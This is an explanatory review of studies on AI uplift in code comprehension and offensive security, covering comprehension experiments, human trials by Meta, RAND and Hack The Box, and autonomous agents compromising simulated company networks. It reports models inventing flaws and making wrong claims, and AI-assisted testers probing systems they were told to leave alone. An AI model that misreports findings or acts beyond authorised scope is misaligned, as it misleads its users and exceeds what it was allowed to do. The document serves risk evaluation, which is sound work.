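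Some students passed tests without understanding the code well. One passed all 13 tests with Copilot but scored only 5 out of 15 on the questions, and described copying and pasting the first solution it gave. Another passed nine tests but got no points for predicting what would happen if someone removed code. Across all 15 students, task performance and understanding were not significantly correlated (−0.29). In a group this small, only a correlation stronger than about 0.5 would be significant, so a moderate link in either direction could have gone unnoticed.

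The students mostly had Copilot write code rather than explain it, and 10 of the 15 said it had not helped them understand the application. In recordings of the sessions, Qiao and colleagues found that the eight students with the higher comprehension scores went back to look at code just after writing it 10.8 times on average, compared with 2.3 times for the other seven. The lower scorers spent 24% of their time reading Copilot's answers, and the higher scorers spent 8%. Checking code may improve understanding, but students who understand more may also be better able to check it.

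### What people know about code they wrote with a model

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* covers 35 students, academic staff and professional developers. Each wrote one short Java routine alone and another with a chat model, and read only the description of a third. The researchers then planted four or five changes in each routine, such as a minus in place of a plus, and asked participants to find them. Participants did not know this test was coming, so they had no special reason to study the code.

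| Code | Changes found | Wrong marks | Time per routine | Time per change found | Adjusted time per change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 2.4% | 2 min 3 s | 37 s | 33 s |
| Written with a model | 80% | 3.4% | 2 min 33 s | 60 s | 42 s |
| Never seen | 66.9% | 12.7% | 4 min 8 s | 109 s | 87 s |

The figure for wrong marks is the share of all marks that pointed to unchanged code. The adjusted times come from a statistical model that accounts for differences between people and tasks and gives less weight to extreme times.

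Participants could not use AI while looking for the changes. The experiment therefore compares how well people know three kinds of code, one of which was written with a model's help. It doesn't test whether AI helps someone read a stranger's code, which would have required giving some participants a model while they searched the routine they had never seen.

The experiment does show that writing code with a model may make people worse at checking it later. Participants wrote the routine in 14.5 minutes with the model and 24.7 minutes without it. They then took only 30 seconds longer to check the routine written with the model, but missed 20% of the changes instead of 11.5%. The time saved in writing far exceeded the extra time spent checking, but a reviewer responsible for security may care more about the missed changes.

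Memory explains part of the difference. Participants said they had remembered the original code for 59% of the changes they found in their own routine, but for 34% of those they found in the routine written with the model. Someone who remembers what they typed can notice a changed line without working out what it does. The test took place in the same session, so the advantage of self-written code might shrink over weeks or months.

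*The Comprehension Gap* also summarises three other experiments. In Shen and Tamkin's, which had 52 participants, developers who learned an unfamiliar code library with AI scored lower on a later quiz, especially if they had let the model write the code. Balepur and colleagues found that, among 54 students, those who built a website with a coding agent knew much less about their own code than those who used a chatbot. Alakmeh and colleagues found no major difference in how well 21 participants understood code with and without AI.

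However, Qiao and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Yan and colleagues in which AI helped people understand code. The tool in that study placed short explanations next to newly generated code, so an assistant designed to explain code may affect understanding differently from one that people use mainly to write it.

### AI as a reading aid

In two experiments from 2026, people had a model to help them read code, which is closer to the situation of the analyst with her old file-sharing program.

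White, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, asked 20 students to read six pieces of Java code, each about 30, 45 or 70 lines long. For three of the pieces, the students could ask Google's Gemini questions on a second screen. After each piece, they answered four multiple-choice questions with the code still visible but without Gemini, so the scores measure what they could work out without the assistant. They averaged 3.22 out of 4 on the pieces they had read with Gemini and 3.23 on the others.

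The test was too easy to show much. Students without Gemini scored so close to the maximum that Gemini could have added at most 0.77 points. The experiment also could not measure how much faster Gemini made them, because students had to spend at least 2.5 to 3.5 minutes on each piece of code, depending on its length, and were moved on automatically after 4 to 6 minutes.

The researchers also measured mental effort by timing how quickly students pressed a button when a small motor on their arm or shoulder buzzed, which it did every few seconds. People react more slowly when another task takes up more of their attention. With Gemini, reactions were 11.2% slower overall, although students did not rate the work as significantly harder or easier. Reactions were still 6.9% slower during the questions, when Gemini was no longer available.

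The reaction times can't show whether Gemini harmed understanding. White and colleagues suggest that students who had relied on Gemini understood the code less well and had to work harder to answer. This is plausible, because about a quarter of the students described reading its explanations instead of the code. But the scores do not show weaker understanding, and the students may also have been tired from switching between the code and the chat. The researchers also acknowledge that extra effort can reflect deeper engagement.

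Todisco, Della Porta and colleagues (2026), in *TARS*, tested an assistant that adapts its explanations to the reader's experience and preferences. Eighteen practitioners, researchers and students each wrote explanations of four pieces of Java code, two with the assistant and two without. They took 224 seconds on average with the assistant, 26% less than the 304 seconds they took without it. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.085), which the abstract omits. Markers judged seven of the explanations written with the assistant fully correct, compared with four of those written without it, so the answers were not obviously worse when people worked faster.

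The published test statistic matches a test that treats the 36 task times with the assistant and the 36 without it as coming from different people, although everyone worked both ways. Comparing each person's times with and without the assistant would probably have been more sensitive, so the saving may be real even though the test did not detect it.

It is less clear that people understood the code faster. They could not copy the assistant's explanation, but they could read it while writing their own, and rewording an explanation is quicker than composing one. The code also came from a public dataset that researchers use to test language models, so the model may have seen the original descriptions, which served as the answer key. Todisco and colleagues also report a lower mental workload, but participants rated only their work with the assistant, and the researchers compared those ratings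 with the middle of the scale.

Neither experiment shows whether an assistant helps people reach the same understanding sooner. White's students answered without the assistant but had little control over their reading time, while Todisco's participants could work at their own pace but kept the assistant until the end.

### What unfamiliarity costs

How much time a reading aid could save depends on how much unfamiliar code slows people down. If an assistant could give a newcomer everything an insider knows, the newcomer could work at the insider's speed, so comparing how long the two take gives a rough idea of the most time an assistant could save.

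In *The Comprehension Gap*, people took about 2.7 times as long to find each planted change in code they hadn't seen before as in their own code. One sentence in the paper mistakenly reverses this comparison. Each program was a single routine, so the experiment didn't test how people find their way around a larger system.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a paper from METR, compares how long contractors and maintainers took to resolve a handful of real issues (requests for a fix or a change) from one of METR's own software projects. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. A maintainer fixed one issue in 5 minutes and a contractor took 81, with equally good results. On another, the maintainer took 20 minutes and the contractor 113, and the contractor's solution still needed changes before the project could use it.

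METR's contractors were skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, so general inexperience is unlikely to explain the gap. Understanding the code is probably not the whole explanation, because maintainers also know what their colleagues want and may have met similar problems before. The comparison covers only a few issues in one project, so the range of 5 to 18 is a rough guide at best.

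The difference seems to be smaller among colleagues. Borg, Tornhill and Mones (2023), in *U Owns the Code That Changes and How Marginal Owners Resolve Issues*, analysed records from 40 private software projects. In low-quality code, developers who had written little of a file took 45% longer to make small changes, and 93% longer to make large ones, than developers who had written more of it. They were working on their own organisation's software and, unlike an outside analyst, may have known the rest of the system well. The study was also observational, so one group may have received harder changes than the other.

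Few people have measured how long it takes to learn a whole code base. For *GazePrinter*, an experiment that showed novices where experts had looked in the code, researchers asked 40 novices how long they usually take to learn a new code base. Eight spoke of minutes, fourteen of hours, eight of days, four of weeks, two of months and one of a year. These answers rely on memory, and they are not directly comparable because some novices wanted only an overview while others wanted to know the code well enough to change it. Even so, they suggest that an experiment with a few minutes' reading leaves out most of what people mean by learning a new code base.

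### Experts who already know their code

The large trials with experienced developers mainly tested work on code they already knew. METR asked open-source developers to list tasks on their own projects, then randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. In an update on this work, METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI between February and June 2025 (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer).

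This result is often relevant to claims about AI and productivity, but it is weak evidence about unfamiliar code. The developers already knew their projects, so AI could save them little of the time a newcomer spends learning the code. They may still have spent time writing requests and checking the answers. A newcomer would spend that time too, but would have more to gain.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The original developers now took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both results are compatible with no effect and with a substantial speed-up. Someone who took 38% less time would be 1.6 times as fast.

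METR considers these results unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. AI probably helps most with the missing tasks and people, so the trial likely understates the benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged some developers from joining.

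The time developers spent on a task also became harder to measure, because some set an agent to work and did something else while they waited. METR believes that developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but describes its data as very weak evidence of how much more.

People's own estimates are much higher. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR gives reasons to doubt the size of the reported benefits. Its own staff gave the lowest estimates of how much AI added to the value of their work, perhaps because they knew that earlier participants had misjudged their gains.

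A trial with security experts could run into the same problems if those experts have come to depend on AI. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, and a return to fixed tasks that participants do not choose. Fixed tasks would stop people from holding back the work that suits AI best, and would let researchers choose code that is new to everyone. They would not help with experts who refuse to take part.

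### From students and short programs to experts and large systems

Students are a poor guide to how much time AI saves experts. In the experiment with reverse engineers, novices gained clearly from AI and experts did not, so a speed-up measured in students may be too high for experts. But experts may understand more of what a model tells them, because they know what to ask and which answers look suspicious, so the students' results may understate how well experts understand code when they use AI.

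Job titles and years of work may not show who resembles an expert. In *The Comprehension Gap*, each one-point increase in self-rated programming skill on a five-point scale was associated with 37% less time per planted change. Each extra year of professional experience was associated with about 5% more time, after adjusting for the other ratings. Participants in a mixed group of students and professionals may therefore differ more in skill than in anything indicated by their job titles. White and colleagues found no sign that experience with Java changed the extra effort of using Gemini, but their 20 students were too few to rule out a difference.

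The short programs are another limitation, because finding the relevant code in them takes much less work than in a large system. An assistant could save time on that search too. One of Qiao's students used Copilot mainly for searching, even in a code base of under 4,000 lines.

Very short tasks can also make a speed-up look smaller than it is. The METR researchers watched recordings of 50 attempts by their contractors. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. If such overhead takes five minutes of a ten-minute task, an assistant that doubles the speed of everything else cuts the task to 7.5 minutes, which makes people look only 1.3 times as fast.

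The size of these effects is therefore weak evidence about experts working on complex systems. The finding that people can finish a task without understanding the code is more likely to apply to them, because this can happen whenever a model can do the work and a person accepts the result. Experts may check more carefully than students, but they also have deadlines and may stop reading the code once the tests pass. None of these experiments measured how often experts do this.

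Stronger models could change the results in either direction. Todisco's participants used GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model, and those in *The Comprehension Gap* used a model run on the researchers' own computers with its reasoning mode switched off. Better models may give explanations that teach people more about unfamiliar code, but they can also complete more of the work correctly at the first attempt, which gives people less reason to read the code or the explanation.

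## Trials that measure success on security tasks

Trials that count completed security tasks measure offensive capability more directly than comprehension tests do. A developer who accepts code without understanding it may have trouble later when it breaks, but an attacker may need it to work only once. However, when people with AI complete more tasks, the count doesn't show whether they understood the target better, kept going for longer or simply passed on what the model produced.

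### Meta's trial in 2024

Shortly before releasing its Llama 3 models, Meta ran an early trial with 62 of its employees, half of them experts in offensive security (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024, *CYBERSECEVAL 3*). Each spent an hour on a simulated attack with internet access but no language model, then an hour on another with both internet access and Llama 3 405B. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's main paper on the models, the two challenges were about equally difficult.

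Neither experts nor novices completed significantly more phases of the attack with the model, although Wan and colleagues mention marginal benefits for novices. Everyone worked without the model first, so practice could have exaggerated its benefit and tiredness could have hidden it. The researchers also warn that success rates varied so much between people that the trial could detect only large effects. The trial is therefore weak evidence against a moderate benefit for experts, even from a 2024 chatbot.

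### The RAND trial for the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute commissioned a larger trial from RAND, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people below expert level worked on three multi-step challenges, which covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Participants had eight hours. RAND randomly gave half of them access to AI models, which they used as chatbots. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

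AI's effects on whether participants completed a whole challenge were mostly not statistically significant. On the easiest challenge, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among participants with a technical background. Almost nobody finished the harder challenges, with or without AI.

These differences are uncertain. If half of the participants were novices, about 39 with AI and 39 without, a rough 95% confidence interval around the 18 points would extend about 20 points either way, from slightly below zero to almost 40. The 13-point gap between novices and technical participants would be even more uncertain, by 25 to 30 points either way. Technical participants may also have had less room to improve, if many of them could finish the easiest challenge unaided. It is therefore reasonable to guess from this trial that novices gain more, which agrees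 with what Basque and colleagues found in reverse engineering, but the trial doesn't establish it.

The harder challenges are even less informative, because when a task is so hard that almost everyone fails, AI can help people a good deal without enabling them to finish. RAND's follow-up, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), found that agents could solve every one of these challenges in under an hour, so the trial's result applies to people using the chatbots of 2025.

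Refusals probably reduced the benefit too. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those people needed three or more follow-up messages.

### Why the times of finishers can mislead

Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI than without it, and technical participants 1.4 times faster. Neither difference was statistically significant. These figures also leave out everyone who failed, a problem that a bigger sample would not fix. Although AI access was assigned at random, the people who finished with AI may be different kinds of people from those who finished without it.

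In an invented example, two of ten novices finish without AI, after 6 and 7 hours. In an equally skilled group with AI, the corresponding two people still take 6 and 7 hours, but three others finish in 2 hours each because the model's output happens to contain the answers. AI let more people finish but saved no time for those who would have finished anyway. The average time among finishers still falls from 6.5 hours to 3.8, which looks like a 1.7-fold speed-up.

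The bias can also make AI look less helpful than it is, when AI helps slow people finish tasks they would otherwise have failed. A time limit can have the same effect, because it removes the slowest people from the average, and more of them may be in the group without AI.

Counting how many people have finished by each hour avoids these problems because it keeps everyone in the comparison. In the example, three people with AI and none without it have finished after three hours. By the end, five people with AI and two without it have finished. A reader can then see that AI increased early successes, without mistaking this for a general gain in speed.

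### Onboarding and execution

AI helped RAND's novices most with the first questions in each challenge. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some mix of basic skills and motivation to continue. They contrast it with "execution" uplift, which applies to all the tasks.

The two can be hard to tell apart, because people have to answer the early questions to reach the later ones. The table shows an invented challenge with three questions. Without AI, half of the people who reach each question answer it. In the second row, AI raises that share to 80% for the first question and doesn't change it for the other two. In the third row, AI raises the share to 60% for every question.

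| | Answer question 1 | Answer question 2 | Answer question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 50% | 25% | 13% |
| AI helps with question 1 only | 80% | 40% | 20% |
| AI helps a little with every question | 60% | 36% | 22% |

If AI helps only at the start, its advantage shrinks from 30 points to 15 and then to about 8, whereas if it helps a little throughout, the advantage stays at around 10. RAND's result looks more like the first pattern. But the advantage can also shrink because later questions are much harder. If only one person in twenty could answer the third question, even a steady boost would produce a gap of about one point there, which is too small to notice.

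Looking only at the people who reach a later question doesn't solve this. If AI gets weaker participants past the first question, those who continue with AI will be weaker on average than those who continue without it, which can hide a real benefit on later questions.

Onboarding uplift is consistent with the idea that AI helps people orient themselves in an unfamiliar system. The reverse engineers in Votipka's study began with an overview of the program, and a model that explains the program could shorten that step. But RAND did not measure understanding separately, and the uplift has other possible explanations. Participants who expect the model to help may simply persist for longer, a possibility that led RAND to recommend that security teams prepare for more persistent attackers. Or the model may have supplied the first answers outright, which would raise participants' scores without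 improving their understanding of the system.

Which explanation is right matters for the claim that comprehension is a precursor of attacks. If AI helps by keeping people motivated, a test of understanding would not measure the effect at all.

A novice has to learn what the tools do and what an attack usually involves, while an expert already knows this but still has to understand each new program. The "foundational skills" that RAND mentions are the kind a novice has to learn, so a large onboarding effect among novices is poor evidence that AI would help an expert with unfamiliar code.

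### What competitors did with an assistant

Records of what people type to an AI can show more about why it helps. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that logged its conversations and offered it to competitors in a 24-hour university contest with 17 new challenges. They reported the study in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* and later published it as *From Assistance to Autonomy*. Of the 95 competitors, 41 took part in the study, most of them undergraduates. The logs contain 2,299 messages from 38 people. The study had no control group without AI, so it can show how people used the assistant but not how much it raised their scores.

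Before the contest, 80% of participants said they would work with AI by trial and error, and about 60% expected to refine answers with it. In practice, they most often pasted in the whole challenge with a short instruction to solve it. They typically ran a suggested command and reported the output within 23 seconds, and rejected fewer than 1% of the commands after reviewing them. The person who wrote the challenges read a sample of the logs and thought that some participants were doing little more than relaying commands and output between the model and the computer.

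These habits suggest that many competitors were not using AI to understand the problem. Speed alone doesn't prove this, since an expert can read a short command in a few seconds and may learn more from running it than from studying it. Running a wrong command also does little harm in a contest. Still, these logs are weak evidence that success came mainly through better understanding.

One competitor did use the assistant to learn. They reported no experience in any of the contest's subjects, asked many questions about the concepts involved, and came second among the participants with no experience. They said the assistant helped them solve several challenges they could not have solved otherwise, and that their main difficulty was not knowing what to ask. An average over all competitors would combine this kind of success with that of people who pasted in the task and got lucky.

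Competitors who had used AI more often for security challenges succeeded in 62% of their tasks with the assistant, compared with 27% for those with little such experience. Tang and colleagues attribute much of this gap to better prompts. But they measured experience by how many security challenges people said they had already solved with AI, so the experienced group had succeeded at similar tasks before and may have done better for reasons other than their prompts. The less experienced users also accounted for 91% of the cases in which a safety restriction interfered, so the refusals in RAND's trial may partly reflect how novices phrase their requests.

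Some low-scoring teams submitted the same challenge repeatedly, hoping for a better answer. This worked 13% of the time, about half the usual success rate for novices. Resubmitting may be a poor strategy, but the rate may also be low because people are more likely to repeat a request when the challenge is hard.

### A newcomer's account

A second study from February 2026, Schachner and Wachter's *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, describes onboarding in detail but gives very little evidence of how much AI helps with it. Its "novice" is a single computer science student, who is also one of the two authors. She had about six years' experience running computer systems but had never entered a security contest. She attempted five challenges from an Austrian competition using an AI framework that plans steps and operates security tools. The researchers compared her results with survey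 answers from 29 people who had tried the same challenges the year before.

She solved four of the five. Her times do not show a consistent advantage:

| Challenge | Student with AI | Average in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 7 hours | 1.8 hours |
| Easy, web | 1 hour | 0.8 hours |
| Easy, miscellaneous | 1 hour | 2.3 hours |
| Medium | Not solved after 10 hours | 3.3 hours |
| Hard | 4 hours | 7.7 hours |

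Some of these averages come from very few people, and all of them rely on memory. This is also not a comparison of AI with no AI, because only 31% of the survey respondents said they had no experience using AI in their work. The student had already practised with the framework on other challenges.

Her written reflections are more useful. Before the study, she found such contests intimidating and didn't know where to start. She said the AI gave her an overview of possible approaches, broke problems into small steps and made the work feel less overwhelming. She also believed she could now do beginner-level tasks alone. RAND's onboarding uplift might feel like this to the person experiencing it, with both better orientation and more confidence. But nobody tested what she could do without the AI, and the other author, who analysed her reflections, had supervised the project.

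CyLab Academy's *Skill or Shortcut*, which uses data from a competition platform, also suggests that AI helps people start faster. It warns of a widening gap between people's ability to use AI systems and their ability to understand and supervise them.

### Hack The Box's comparison of teams

The biggest numbers come from Hack The Box, a company that sells security training and runs competitions. Its *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* compares 120 teams using AI agents under human supervision with 958 human-only teams. They competed for 72 hours in November 2025 on the same 36 challenges. The company reports that 73.3% of the AI teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the human-only teams, but it also counts 87 successful AI teams, which would be 72.5%.

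Teams chose which category to enter, so AI may not explain the difference. People who build or sell security agents had a good reason to enter as AI teams, and at least some did. Tang and colleagues tested a commercial agent that had been among the event's best performers. The human-only category probably attracted more casual competitors. The event controlled only the challenges and the time, although Hack The Box calls it a controlled comparison. Hack The Box also has a commercial interest in the conclusion that companies should train their staff to work with AI.

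The company's main result is that AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that of human teams. The company calculated this by dividing the AI teams' solve rate by the human teams' rate for each challenge, then averaging the ratios, which gives rarely solved challenges a lot of influence. For example, if AI teams solve one challenge 50% of the time and human teams 40%, and the rates for a harder challenge are 4% and 0.8%, the ratios are 1.25 and 5, which average about 3.1. But across both challenges, the AI teams' solve rate is 27% and the human teams' is 20.4%, a ratio of only 1.3. For teams that completed at least one challenge, the report also gives overall solve rates of 27% for AI teams and 16% for human teams, a ratio of 1.7.

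The AI teams' advantage narrowed from 3.2 times among all teams to 1.69 times among the top 5%. This agrees with other signs that AI helps weaker people more, but the advantage would narrow somewhat anyway, because a human team that already solves most of the challenges leaves little room for an AI team to do better. The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges, and the best AI team solved 32. The top 5% figure is also based on few teams, since 5% of 120 AI teams would be only six.

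The speed advantage shows the opposite pattern and is largest among the top teams. The company reports that AI teams in the top 5% were about 4.1 times as fast, while AI teams in general were 1.4 times as fast, based on medians among the teams that solved each challenge. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*, a news report on the same data, describes AI teams as marginally slower on average. Both can be true if most AI teams were quick but a few were slow enough to raise the average time. IT Brief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) adds that weaker AI teams were 12.5% slower than comparable human-only teams, often because they got stuck in unproductive loops.

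RAND tentatively found the opposite, a larger speed-up for novices. The results are hard to compare because RAND's participants used chatbots and Hack The Box's teams used agents. An agent can follow a bad idea for hours if nobody recognises that it is bad, so expertise may matter more for supervising an agent than for questioning a chatbot. But both comparisons include only those who succeeded, and Hack The Box also chose its top teams by their results.

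Hack The Box is more cautious about its 2026 competition, in which 17 of the top 25 teams had agent accounts but only 16 of the next 75 did. *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* acknowledges that this doesn't prove the agents caused the better results. The agent accounts submitted only 4.2% of all solutions, although people in any team may have used AI without a separate account.

### Experienced testers

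The published trial that comes closest to testing experts is *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026). The researchers recruited 40 people with penetration testing experience, 26 of whom had sustained or extensive experience. They paired participants, mainly by experience, and randomly gave one person in each pair an AI coding agent running on a DeepSeek model. Everyone had eight hours to test an identical simulated company network. Participants could report any number of weaknesses, and experts checked each one and gave it points for severity.

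People with AI scored 65.95 points on average, compared with 26.75 for those without it. The person with AI did better in 18 of the 20 pairs, which would happen by chance less than once in a thousand trials if AI made no difference. Thirteen people with AI got far enough to find weaknesses in the internal network, compared with three without it. However, the highest individual score, 158, went to someone working without AI.

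This is much stronger evidence of uplift than RAND's trial provides, and it comes from more experienced people. Scoring may explain part of the contrast, because RAND mainly measured whether people finished a whole challenge, while Yu's trial counted partial progress by awarding points for every weakness. The newer AI could also run commands itself, which RAND's chatbots did not do.

It is far less clear that the participants understood the network better. All 20 people with AI began by handing it the whole task. The same AI working alone scored 76, more than the average person who used it, which means much of the benefit might have come without any human understanding. Of the 13 people who reached the internal network, 12 got in through the same entry point, which suggests that the model strongly influenced the route they took.

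People seem to have contributed something, because the AI working alone did not reach the internal network. But the researchers ran it alone only once, and seven of the people using it also failed at that point. Judging by the logs, decisions about when to continue seem to have mattered. One participant accepted the AI's answer that no options remained and stopped. Another got the same kind of answer, asked for a broader search and eventually got through. The reason may have been expert insight into the network or persistence, and Yu and colleagues did not test what participants understood.

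AI also produced more work for the people checking the results. The experts rejected 25.5% of the weaknesses reported by participants with AI and, judging from the published totals, about 19% of those reported by participants without it. Fifteen people with AI tested systems they had been told to leave alone, compared with two without it. A client would object to this, but such limits would not bind a criminal.

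Penetration testers are not necessarily experts in unfamiliar code. Happe and Cito found that much of testers' work relies on known vulnerabilities and wrong settings, and participants in this trial were exploring a network rather than analysing one complex program. There appears to be no published randomised trial with expert vulnerability researchers, who look for new flaws in such programs. Companies may have run studies of this kind. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) says Amazon's tests of the model's offensive abilities included studies with human experts.

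## Whether human understanding or automation is the main route

To find out how much of AI's benefit to attackers comes from better understanding, researchers would have to measure understanding and attack success in the same people. In an invented example, a company gives half of its analysts, chosen at random, an AI model to use on an unfamiliar program. It then tests what each analyst understands without the AI, and records who manages to attack the program. Of those without AI, 40% succeed, compared with 70% of those with it, a gain of 30 percentage points. AI also raises the average understanding score by 2 points. Among analysts with the same access to AI, each extra point of understanding goes with a success rate 6 percentage points higher. The part of the gain that runs through understanding is then:

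gain in understanding × effect of each point on success = 2 × 6 = 12 percentage points

The other 18 percentage points come from something other than understanding. For example, the model may have written a working exploit or kept people from giving up. Understanding accounts for 40% of the gain, so it matters here but is not the main route.

### What the split assumes

This calculation assumes that no hidden factor affects both understanding and success. Only access to the AI is randomized, so part of the 6 percentage points may reflect skill rather than understanding. If half of it does, each point of understanding adds only 3 percentage points, and only 6 of the 30 percentage points come from better understanding.

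Researchers can adjust for skill if they test it beforehand. Persistence is harder to adjust for, because AI may change it during the trial. People who keep going longer may both learn more about the program and succeed more often, even if what they learned didn't help them succeed.

Errors in the understanding score bias the result in the opposite direction. If half of the variation in scores is noise, the true link between understanding and success is twice as strong as the measured one. Each point on the score would then add 12 percentage points to the success rate, and understanding would account for most of the gain.

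| Situation | True effect of each point | Gain through understanding | Gain by other routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The measured link is accurate | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Half of the link reflects skill | 3 | 6 | 24 |
| Half of the variation in scores is noise | 12 | 24 | 6 |

Two ordinary problems can therefore change the estimate from a fifth of the gain to four fifths. AI may also change how much understanding matters. For example, each point of understanding might add 6 percentage points without AI but only 2 with it, because the model does work that used to require understanding. The part of the gain that comes through understanding would then be either 12 or 4 percentage points, depending on which figure the researchers use.

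The split is also hard to estimate precisely. Suppose the researchers measure the 2 points and the 6 percentage points each with a standard error a quarter of its size, which would be good for a trial of this kind. The 95% confidence interval around their product, 12, would still run from about 4 to 20, or from an eighth to two thirds of the gain.

The main trials with security workers don't contain the data for this calculation. Basque and colleagues measured understanding but did not let participants carry out the attack. Yu and colleagues, and Aguirre and colleagues in RAND's trial, measured success but not understanding. Qiao and colleagues measured both understanding and finished work, but their participants were students working on a web application.

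The split also applies only to attacks in which a person takes part. If an agent carries out the whole attack, none of its success comes from human understanding. Which route is the main one therefore depends largely on whether strong models still need an expert.

### Experts who direct and check the work

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a limited group of organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws. According to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention*, several early users who described their experience in May consistently found that such models worked best alongside experienced security researchers, who guided the work and separated exploitable flaws from noise.

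Palo Alto Networks, a security company, found 75 bugs with models from Anthropic and OpenAI, compared with its usual 5 to 10 a month. About 30% of the models' reports were false alarms, although this share fell as the company adapted the models to its own systems. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the data-transfer tool curl, said Mythos had found one minor flaw and several false alarms in its code. Cisco wrote that models make wrong claims often enough to make "unreviewed output worthless". Without such review, three participants in Basque and colleagues' study accepted a flaw that the model had invented.

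These are companies' impressions, not trial results, and some of the companies sell security products or services. They are good evidence that expertise helped, but weaker evidence that understanding the particular program helped. Someone who knows which kinds of flaw are exploitable can reject many false alarms without studying the whole program. Similarly, the hacker in Votipka's interviews who found nothing all summer lacked knowledge of flaws more than knowledge of the program.

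Palo Alto Networks' product chief, Lee Klarich, told Axios that attackers would not have the same learning curve because they are already experts in how attacks work. If he is right, the need for experts will not slow skilled attackers much, though it could still hold back novices.

False alarms are also less of a problem for an attacker than for a defender. A defender has to review every report because any of them may be real, while an attacker needs only one that works. If 30% of reports are false and an attacker can test them by trying them, finding a real flaw takes 1.4 attempts on average. Models can also do some of the checking. Cisco got better results when it instructed its systems to make checkable claims and then verify them. Human review may therefore have been needed in May 2026 partly because of the limits of the tools.

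### Broad search and deep study

Doubts about the value of deep understanding predate language models. In November 2019, Nosco and colleagues ran an experiment with 12 people from US Cyber Command, the military's hacking and network defence organisation. More than half of the 15 people who applied had less than a year of hacking experience. The participants worked in two teams of six, and each team spent four working days on each of two bug-finding methods.

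In the deep study, a team worked on two programs that accept network connections by default in OpenWrt, an operating system for routers. In the broad search, the team could choose from about 1,000 other OpenWrt programs, and its leader encouraged people to give up quickly on difficult ones. Both approaches relied on automated testing for crashes, and the participants' main job was to write harnesses, small pieces of code that connect a program to the testing tool. Afterwards the researchers ran every harness three times for 24 hours each, because the results depend partly on chance.

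| Team and approach | Harnesses | Bugs found in the three trials |
|---|---|---|
| Team A, deep study | 8 | 3, 2, 3 |
| Team A, broad search | 42 | 31, 23, 40 |
| Team B, broad search | 61 | 42, 49, 40 |
| Team B, deep study | 12 | 4, 4, 4 |

Broad search found 23 to 49 bugs per trial, about 11 times as many on average as deep study, which found 2 to 4. Most of the difference came from the number of harnesses. The teams wrote about five times as many for broad search, and each harness found roughly twice as many bugs. The difference is significant when the researchers combine both teams' results (p = 0.002), but the test counts three runs of the same harnesses as separate evidence even though only two teams wrote them.

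The choice of programs was very unequal. A thousand programs contain more bugs than two, and the two in the deep study needed more skill than most of the others. Nosco and colleagues accept both points but reply that real software gives hackers the same choice, and that committing to one program is not the easiest way to find bugs. This is a good reply if a flaw in any of the programs would do, but it doesn't help an attacker who has to get into one particular system. Deep study may then be the only option, and it can work. The researchers mention a team at Google that found 26 bugs in Apple's Safari browser over a year, after work that required a good understanding of the program.

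The experiment also didn't compare people with automation. Participants in the broad search still had to learn enough about each program to test it, so the result favours understanding many programs a little over understanding two well. And it covers only bugs that crash a program. The analyst's file-sharing program doesn't crash when it leaves a folder readable, so this kind of testing would probably miss the flaw however many harnesses she wrote.

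Even so, the experiment shows how attackers could find more flaws without understanding any program better. AI agents could help them find many more if the agents can work out the little that needs to be understood about each new program.

### Agents without expert direction

For RAND's retest, published in June 2026, Sperisen and colleagues used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each challenge from the human trial in under an hour, and solving all of them cost less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and the researchers stepped in only when a process got stuck.

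On these challenges, an attacker needed neither expertise nor an understanding of the target. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from automation, because the models had also changed. Some people in the human trial might have succeeded with Opus 4.6 as a chatbot. The researchers also saw one model save time and money by building on what a different model had already done to the target, so at least one of the times or costs may be lower than a fresh start would require. The targets were passive, and RAND now recommends testing against defenders who can detect and counter an attack.

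In December, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a harder test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Unlike in its earlier tests, AISI did not plant a route for the models to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models compromised the network without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11, according to *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) by the news site Thesis9. An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra.

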